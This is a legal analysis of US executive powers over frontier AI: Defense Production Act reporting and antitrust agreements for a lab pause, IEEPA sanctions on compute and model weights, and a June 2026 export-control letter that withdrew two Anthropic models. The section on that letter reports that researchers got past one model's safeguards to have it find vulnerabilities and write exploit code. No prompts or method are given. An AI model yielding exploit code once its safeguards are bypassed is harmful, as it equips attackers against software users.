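Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no known model had reached when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days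 at full theoretical speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, without publishing a rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described this as a survey that required companies to share safety data whenever they trained a new large language model. Bullock and colleagues found that the department had released almost no details about the survey by July.

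In September 2024, Commerce proposed a formal rule that would have required an American company to notify the department every quarter if it had trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies. They would have had to report the results of any tests they ran, but the rule didn't require them to run any, so a developer that did little testing might have had little to report.

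Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the order was legal. They objected that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, but this objection is weak against a reporting requirement that lets a company continue training. They also argued that AI did not present a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues reply that section 705 doesn't require one. They think the information might, at most, have to be relevant to national defense, and the government already listed safe and secure AI among its critical technologies. They also cite a 2018 Commerce survey of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain, which included more than ten pages on companies' security spending.

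But they found the order unusual in other ways. Earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time, while this reporting duty would continue indefinitely. They also noted that President George H.W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. His objection carries less weight now that Congress has expressly approved industry studies, though a study still differs from a permanent reporting system. A court would probably have accepted the duty if Commerce had tied its questions to the defense industry's use of AI, but questions meant only to protect consumers would have been harder to justify.

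No court decided the matter before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce never finalized its proposed rule, and no federal reporting duty for frontier labs has replaced it. Section 705 has not changed, so a president could restore the duty by executive order.

The power might survive a lapse in the DPA. Under its own terms, it continues for two years after the act ceases to be in effect, but the act's general expiry provision does not exempt it. *Data collection authority of President*, in title 10 of the U.S. Code, contains a nearly identical power that officials could use as a fallback for studies of the defense industry.

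### How competitors get an antitrust defense

Section 708 offers companies protection from antitrust suits if they cooperate under government supervision. Unlike most of the DPA, it has no sunset, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness programs, as Trump did in his memorandum to Hegseth.
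2. A Senate-confirmed official takes charge. At least ten days before approaching companies, the official must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and must also get the attorney general's approval for the talks.
3. The official issues rules for developing and carrying out agreements, after public notice and comment. The Energy Department's rules, published in the eCFR, are one example.
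4. Companies develop the agreement at meetings that the official chairs and representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The official must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and keep a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the subject qualifies for a closed meeting.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must also publish a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
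6. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the attorney general renew their findings.

A company that is sued must prove that it acted within the approved agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The attorney general or the official in charge can end the agreement at any time, which removes protection for anything the companies do afterward.

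The official can skip the initial consultation and publish the rules later if an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary. A cyberattack that shut down part of the power grid would qualify as such an event, but fear of what the next model might do would not be enough.

### Oil, ships and face masks

American oil companies used a section 708 agreement in 1951 to coordinate supplies for allies after Iran nationalized its oil industry. Shipping companies have a long-standing agreement to provide vessels for military needs.

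The best-known recent example is the pandemic agreement that FEMA put into effect on August 17, 2020. It allowed manufacturers and distributors to share information and coordinate deliveries of medical supplies such as protective equipment and diagnostic tests. Trump had delegated the necessary authority on March 27, so the process took almost five months even during an emergency.

In April 2020, the Justice Department gave medical distributors quicker reassurance by issuing an expedited business review letter, which tells companies whether the department intends to challenge their plans. But such a letter doesn't prevent customers or state governments from suing, whereas section 708 gives companies a defense against those suits too.

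The Justice Department has also approved agreements covering the nuclear fuel supply chain, from mining to reprocessing. All these agreements were meant to increase supplies or get them where they were needed, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would limit supply.

### The 2026 debate over slowing AI

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay saying that Anthropic expected it would slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains why the company's lawyers might advise against agreeing to this with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they generally treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering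 the reasons for them. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

Even if a court did weigh the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because its risks could be catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction. But he notes that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

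In a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied two days later that his company would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

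Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. According to the complaint, no waiver exists. An agreement under Section 708 could provide something close to a waiver, but the government has not announced one for AI.

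### What a section 708 agreement could cover

Bullock and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI companies could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, conduct joint safety research, adopt common standards, or agree to pause training runs or limit their growth.

| Agreement | Antitrust risk without approval | Prospects under section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of attacks and dangerous capabilities | Usually low | Good, though the labs may not need it |
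| Using common safety tests | Moderate, and higher if a failed test blocks a release | Good, if the tests address a national-defense risk |
| Pausing or capping training runs | High | Possible, but difficult |
| Setting prices or dividing customers | Very high | Almost none |

The best argument for allowing a pause is a change Congress made in 2009. Before then, agreements had to help provide for defense through preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply. Congress replaced this language with "to help provide for the national defense." The section's heading still mentions expanding supply, but courts rarely let a heading override the text. If the president found that a model capable of disabling the power grid was a direct threat, an agreement to delay similar models could plausibly qualify.

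The attorney general's finding would be the main obstacle, because the government could not approve a pause if sharing test results or strengthening security would control the danger. Labs would have a better chance with a narrow agreement to stop work on similar models when one fails a test for a specified capability, and to resume once the developers have fixed the problem. An open-ended cap on training would be much harder to justify.

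Section 708 would also not protect the labs if their executives privately agreed to delay a product that the approved plan did not mention. Participants must be reasonably representative of their industry or the relevant part of it, so a few large labs could not simply exclude their rivals. The defense applies only to agreements that the president initiated, so approval now would not protect the conversations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already held.

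Companies could decline to join even a valid agreement. The defense covers only federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so European regulators could still investigate. A pause that omitted Chinese developers might let them catch up.

### Why the labs want a separate waiver

Section 708 is slow and gives the executive branch considerable control. A lab would have to let officials attend its meetings with competitors and inspect related records, and the government could withdraw the lab's legal protection just as a pause was becoming expensive. These are probably good reasons to prefer a waiver from Congress, although it could come with similar conditions.

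Companies have other routes, but Just Security notes that FTC advisory opinions and Justice Department business reviews often take months, and that a law protecting some registered research ventures generally doesn't suit informal safety work. Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave companies more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. According to Mills, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, but would not clearly protect a slowdown.

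Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants that guidance to address when a pause could be lawful.

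The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The dismissal also makes a section 708 agreement on slowing development unlikely for now, because the companies cannot start the process without the president.

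## Blocking transactions under IEEPA

Officials would use IEEPA mostly to stop dealings with foreigners, whereas they would use the DPA mostly to get something made, delivered or disclosed. IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. Presidents then used the old act well beyond trade with enemies. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to regulate banks in 1933 and consumer credit in 1941, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024). In 1977, Congress limited the old act to wartime and passed IEEPA, a narrower law, for other emergencies.

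### What the president can do

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* requires the "unusual and extraordinary threat" behind the declared emergency to have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." The threat can be to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The word "substantial" allows for a threat that originates partly in the United States, such as foreign hackers using an American model.

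The president can then act on property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest," according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. Either the property or the person dealing with it must be subject to US jurisdiction. The foreign interest can come from any country, including an ally such as Canada. The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, defines property to include contracts and services, and counts indirect and contingent interests.

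Presidents mostly use IEEPA in three ways:

- **Blocking** freezes property. The owner keeps title, but nobody may move, sell or use the property without a license. If Treasury blocked a foreign AI company, its American cloud provider would have to stop serving it and hold on to any money it had paid in advance.
- **Prohibiting** forbids a kind of transaction, such as renting accelerators to companies in a named country, and leaves other dealings alone.
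- **Regulating** allows a transaction on conditions. A license might let a cloud company keep a foreign customer if it checks what the customer is training.

IEEPA also lets the president "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Carter used this power to make banks hand over frozen Iranian assets under the deal that ended the hostage crisis, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). But the president could use it to make a lab supply a model to the army only if there were a foreign interest in the model, so the Defense Production Act is the more natural choice.

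Under IEEPA, the president can also require anyone to keep records and report under oath on property in which a foreigner has or has had an interest.

IEEPA makes it much harder for the president to confiscate property than to block transactions in it. The original law did not allow confiscation. After the September 11 attacks, Congress added a clause that allows it in two situations: while the country is fighting in armed hostilities, and after a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked it. The president can then confiscate the property of foreigners who, in the president's judgment, planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used the clause in March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American banks.

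If a foreign government's hackers shut down part of the power grid, a president might call that an attack and use IEEPA's confiscation clause to take accelerators that a complicit foreign company owns in a Texas data center. The clause would not cover accelerators that the company only rents, because they belong to someone else, and it gives the government no claim to an American lab's data center.

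The civil penalty for violating IEEPA can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the first figure to about $378,000 by 2025. A cloud company that rented $40 million of computing time to a blocked customer could therefore owe $80 million, even if the violation was unintentional. Casey and colleagues put the maximum criminal penalty for willful violations at a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Both are far above the DPA's limits. Like the DPA, IEEPA protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply.

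### The exceptions for communication and information

IEEPA does not let the president "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit four kinds of activity. Two of these, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel, matter little for AI. The other two are any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that involves no transfer of anything of value, and the import or export of "information or informational materials."

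Congress added the informational-materials exception in 1988, after officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exception to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to a list of examples that already included films and photographs. The exception does not cover exports that the government controls under certain export rules to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. This exclusion still cites sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a court might have to decide how those sections correspond to today's controls. The exclusion applies only to exports, so it would not help a president who wanted to keep a foreign model out.

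### The TikTok rulings of 2020

The first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok is the best test of how these exceptions apply to an online service. In August 2020, Trump used the 2019 supply-chain emergency to order action against the video app, which was owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then prohibited five kinds of business dealings with TikTok, including distributing it in app stores and providing it with internet hosting. The prohibitions did not bar the app's 100 million American users from exchanging videos, but would soon have left them without a working service.

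Three people who made videos on TikTok sued, and in October 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the Commerce Department's prohibitions in *Marland v. Trump*. Judge Wendy Beetlestone reasoned that TikTok videos are informational materials, much like films, and that the prohibitions would stop users from exchanging them with people abroad. Commerce had regulated only business transactions, but Congress had forbidden indirect regulation of such exchanges too.

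In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result in TikTok's own case, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, but applied a different test, based on what the government was trying to control. Under this test, an order regulates information indirectly if it aims to control information by restricting something else, such as hosting. If the order has another aim and only incidentally burdens information, it may stand. As an example, Judge Carl Nichols said the government might be able to shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs along with its papers, but could not cut off the paper's internet hosting to keep out Russian propaganda.

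The government failed even this more lenient test. According to its own documents, it wanted to keep Americans' data from China and Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Propaganda is information, and Commerce had described the data as including "text, images, video, and audio." Nichols also found that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily, because it never considered waiting to see whether ByteDance would sell TikTok's American business. An agency that bans a foreign-owned AI service might lose for the same reason if a sale would solve the problem.

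The government had warned that losing would create an "IEEPA-free zone." *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) called Beetlestone's injunction "extraordinary." Both rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court had chosen between the tests. The exceptions limit only what a president can do under IEEPA, so Congress could go further. It later passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

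### Are model weights informational material?

No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights or a chatbot's answers. The closest precedent, *United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011), is about software for the chemical industry. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold Iran's state petrochemical company a subscription to ChemPlan, a program that combined a database with a planning tool. Users could change the inputs to see what a project would cost under different market conditions. Amirnazmi received a four-year prison sentence for violating IEEPA and other offenses.

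The Third Circuit upheld his convictions and accepted a Treasury rule that the exception does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Under the court's reading, the exception protects mass-produced material but not material made to a particular buyer's specifications.

A court could reasonably conclude that published model weights are closer to a machine than to a book, especially if the government objected to what the model could do, such as finding software flaws, rather than to any ideas it expressed. Published weights do look mass-produced, because the file is complete before anyone downloads it, everyone gets the same one, and it would fit on a disc of the kind Congress listed. But ChemPlan was also a finished product, and it lost protection largely because of what users could do with it. A model is far more adaptable. Weights that a lab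 had trained to one foreign customer's specifications would have an even weaker claim to protection.

A chatbot writes each answer for a particular user after that user asks for it, so the answer would seem to fall outside the exception under the Treasury rule. But in the TikTok case, Beetlestone declined to enter a "metaphysical debate" over whether videos exist before users make them, and asked instead whether the ban threatened the exchange of information on a large scale. A ban on a chatbot could threaten that exchange if tens of millions of Americans used it to read about politics or science.

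The exception for personal communications is less promising. Nichols held that a message stays protected even if the platform profits from it, as long as the participants exchange nothing of value with each other. A chatbot company is arguably a participant in the conversation, and subscribers pay it. Someone using a free chatbot has a better argument, but would still have to persuade a court that a conversation with a machine is a personal communication.

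With so much unsettled, the government's stated reasons could decide a case. An order against a Chinese chatbot that cited censorship and propaganda would probably fail both tests. An order that cited evidence of a hidden flaw giving hackers access to users' computers would have a good chance of passing Nichols's test, though not necessarily Beetlestone's.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate … importation" does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then set tariffs that at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

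Six Supreme Court justices agreed that none of the nine verbs IEEPA uses to grant the president powers, from "investigate" to "prohibit," includes taxing. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA's power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

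Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, who also relied on the major questions doctrine, cited the government's own claims about the stakes, including a $4 trillion reduction in the deficit. Gorsuch wrote that the reasoning of the other three, Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, looked much like the doctrine, since they also gave weight to how new and sweeping the claimed power was. A president with a novel theory of IEEPA should therefore expect skepticism from all six, whether or not they invoke the doctrine.

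However, the doctrine might not defeat every AI order. The dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, but left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

The ruling makes charges on computing much harder to defend than bans. A 10 percent charge on computing time rented by foreigners would very likely fail because it would raise revenue, and calling it a license fee would invite the same objection. A complete ban on the same rentals would be safer because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs IEEPA uses to grant the president power. The government had argued that a power to ban must include the milder step of charging, but the majority answered that taxing is a different kind of power.

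### Rules that already touch compute

Three sets of rules apply IEEPA to the technology behind AI, or would do so.

| Rules | Emergency they rely on | What they do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain rules | 2019, information and communications technology | Let Commerce ban or set conditions on technology from companies that foreign adversaries control | In force |
| Cloud-customer checks | 2015, malicious cyber activity | Would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024 and apparently never made final |
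| Outbound-investment rules | 2023, sensitive technologies in countries of concern | Ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and require notice of others | In force since January 2025 |

Commerce can use the supply-chain rules against one company, as it did with Kaspersky, or against a whole class of products. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. It could write a similar rule for Chinese networking equipment in American data centers without a new emergency declaration.

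The part of the cloud proposal about reporting foreign customers who train large models lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order. But the identity checks come from an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. They also have a strong legal basis, because IEEPA expressly lets the president require records about foreigners' property. However, a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking the American ones too. To justify those questions, the government would probably rely on the president's power to require whatever other information is necessary for enforcement.

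The outbound rules forbid Americans to invest in a Chinese company developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and require them to notify Treasury of investments when the system is trained with more than 10²³. A cluster that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40 percent of full speed, would pass the higher threshold in about three days. In December 2025, Congress passed a law that gives these restrictions a permanent basis outside IEEPA and adds more countries and technologies. Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new rules, so a president will soon be able to limit such investments without renewing the 2023 emergency.

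### A foreign customer renting American accelerators

Suppose a Malaysian company rents 8,000 accelerators in Virginia, and American intelligence agencies learn that it is training a model for a Chinese military contractor. The rental contract is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the threat comes from abroad. The president could block the company or forbid the cloud provider to serve it. If the model was for hacking, the cyber emergency declared in 2015 might be enough, but otherwise the president would need a different emergency declaration.

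IEEPA is especially useful when a foreign customer rents computing time on chips in Virginia, because export controls are easier to apply to chips that leave the country. The customer might argue that the trained model it wants to export is informational material, which IEEPA exempts. It would probably lose, since the order would target military use and the provider is selling computing time, not information. Signing the contract through a Delaware subsidiary would not help much either, because the foreign parent would still have an indirect interest.

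The president's blocking power under IEEPA is weaker when foreigners only subscribe to a service that runs on rented hardware. If an American startup rents accelerators and some of its subscribers live in Malaysia, those subscribers have an interest in their subscriptions but not in the accelerators. The president could order the startup to stop serving them, but an order to stop the startup's own rental would be much harder to justify.

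### An American lab with foreign shareholders

A sovereign wealth fund in the Persian Gulf that owns 6 percent of an American lab clearly has an interest in its shares. The president could forbid the fund to vote them, sell them or buy more. It is much less clear that the fund has an interest in the lab's weights and computing contracts, because a company's property ordinarily belongs to the company, not its shareholders.

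The government would emphasize the word "any," and case law gives it some support. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit upheld a freeze on the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. The court held that a foreigner can have an interest in property without legally owning it, and that the test is who can benefit from the property. But the charity raised money to spend on people abroad, whereas an AI lab does not hold its model weights for the benefit of a foreign minority investor in the same way.

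Treasury also applies a narrower rule in practice, automatically treating a company's assets as blocked only if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of the company. Treasury could change this policy, but if a 6 percent foreign stake were enough, a single foreign-owned share might be too. Almost every large listed company has some foreign shareholders, so IEEPA would then cover most of the economy. A court that held that "regulate" does not include tariffs would be unlikely to read "any interest" that broadly.

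### A wholly domestic training run

IEEPA should not reach an American-owned lab that trains a model on its own accelerators in Ohio for American customers. The chips may have come from Taiwan, but the manufacturer has no interest in them once the lab has paid. The statute's history also supports the lab, since Congress wrote IEEPA partly in response to presidents' domestic use of the Trading with the Enemy Act. In *Learning Resources*, the majority described IEEPA's nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and this training run involves neither.

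Few large training runs are free of foreign interests. Suppose a Japanese bank lent an American lab the money to buy its accelerators and can seize them if the lab defaults. The bank has an interest in the chips, and IEEPA lets the president prohibit the "use" of property in which a foreigner has any interest. Read literally, this would let the president stop a training run on those chips.

The lab's best argument would be that the loan is unrelated to the danger, because IEEPA's powers can be used only against the declared foreign threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) describes a 1975 appeals decision under the old act that required a president's measures to "bear a reasonable relation" to the emergency. A Japanese loan would be a pretext if the president feared what the lab's model could do. If the fear were instead that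 the bank would seize the chips and sell them to a hostile country, that could justify an order about the loan but not an order to stop training.

A president might instead argue that foreign spies could steal an AI lab's model weights. That would be a foreign threat, but before a theft the spies would have no property interest in the weights. The president could use IEEPA against the spies and anyone who dealt with them, but the law would not clearly let the president dictate the lab's security, let alone end its training run.

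### Open-weight models from China

A Chinese company's hosted chatbot is fairly easy to target under IEEPA, because the company supplies the service and receives its users' data. But when the company publishes the model's weights, an American business can download them and run the model on servers in Oregon without sending any money or data to China.

The government could still find a foreign interest in the license that comes with the weights and in any copyright the developer keeps. Both interests are weak, because some licenses let users do almost anything and courts haven't settled whether weights qualify for copyright. The foreign interest is weaker still when an American company retrains the model and releases its own version. The emergency declared in 2019 would probably cover the original download.

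The informational-materials exception is the larger obstacle. These weights are free, finished and identical for everyone, so they are the AI product that best qualifies as mass-produced information. The government's best argument would be that it was banning dangerous software, but it would need evidence that the particular model was dangerous. If it complained only that Chinese models in general repeat the Communist Party's views, it would make the same mistake as in the TikTok order.

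Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce. Commerce could order American websites to stop offering the model's files and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. It could also forbid businesses from using copies they already had. But officials would have no list of who had downloaded the model, and a copy on a company's own servers looks much like any other large file.

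## The export-control order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest AI models. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent statute that, unlike IEEPA, does not require the president to declare a national emergency. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone, including Americans.

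### What counts as an export

ECRA lets Commerce control "dual-use" items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. If an item needs a license, the company must apply before exporting it, and BIS can refuse. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, the same maximums as under IEEPA.

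These regulations used to depend on emergency law. Their original statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed several times and expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the regulations in force, and presidents relied on that emergency for the next 17 years. ECRA then became their "permanent statutory authority," according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Possible New Controls* (2018).

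Sending a file abroad is an export, just as shipping a chip is, so a lab that transmitted its model weights to an office in London would be exporting them. The regulations also cover "deemed exports," in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because the person could take the knowledge home. The rule applies to an engineer from India on a work visa, but not to one with a green card.

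BIS usually imposes license requirements by publishing rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or comment. ECRA expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required." BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters usually concern particular foreign customers and often come before a public rule.

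### The events of June 2026

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier models. He had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

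Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

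Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans.

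The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could test the models it named. The government did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether officials knew of something worse.

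Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. These promises were much like those the government was seeking through the voluntary framework, but it obtained them just after taking Anthropic's best product off the market. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

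### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. The letter cited two legal grounds. One was ECRA's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds have problems. Under the U.S. Code, the emerging-technology power covers technology the government has identified through a process with a public comment period. Fable 5 was three days old, so nobody had commented on controlling it, although Commerce had asked for comments on AI technology in general in 2018. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Officials might answer that a Chinese spy can open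 an account under a Canadian name. Still, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent."

The larger question is whether a foreigner who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control:

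- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the lab's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a recipe would not.
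- **All access to the model.** The letter took this approach, which is the hardest to defend.

BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

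The government's best reply is that access can reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a deemed export.

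The argument from access could also backfire. The regulations exempt software that its maker has published widely. If opening an account amounts to receiving the model, Anthropic had arguably published Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived.

IEEPA would have avoided some of these difficulties, because it covers services as well as exports, and Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. However, IEEPA has an exception for informational materials that ECRA lacks.

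### Ordinary and emergency authority compared

| | Order under IEEPA | The June 12 letter under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The president must declare a national emergency | None |
| Findings | An unusual and extraordinary threat, arising wholly or largely abroad | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or technology identified as emerging and essential to national security |
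| Notice | The declaration is public, though a company may get no warning | A private letter with immediate effect |
| Reports to Congress | Reports on the emergency and the actions taken, updated every six months | An annual report on export controls as a whole |
| Court review | Constitutional claims, and ordinary review of what agencies do | Constitutional claims, and claims that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers |
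| Termination | Lapses after a year unless the president renews the emergency | No expiry date; Commerce can lift it at any time |

The least expected difference is in court review. A company can challenge a department's action under IEEPA through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as TikTok did successfully in 2020. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts Commerce's work under ECRA from the APA's chapter on judicial review and its rulemaking procedure. Anthropic's strongest factual argument was that Commerce had singled out its model for something many others could do. That would be a standard claim of arbitrary action under the APA, but Anthropic could not bring it in that form under ECRA.

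The exemption predates ECRA. The National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, noted that the 1979 act was the only major export-control law with such an exemption. A president cannot normally remove courts' power of review by executive order, so companies had a better argument for ordinary review when the regulations were based on IEEPA than they have now.

A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution. Anthropic could have claimed retaliation, since it was already suing over its Pentagon designation. A judge later called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This evidence would have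 helped Anthropic, but the government could have cited the Amazon report as a security reason for the order.

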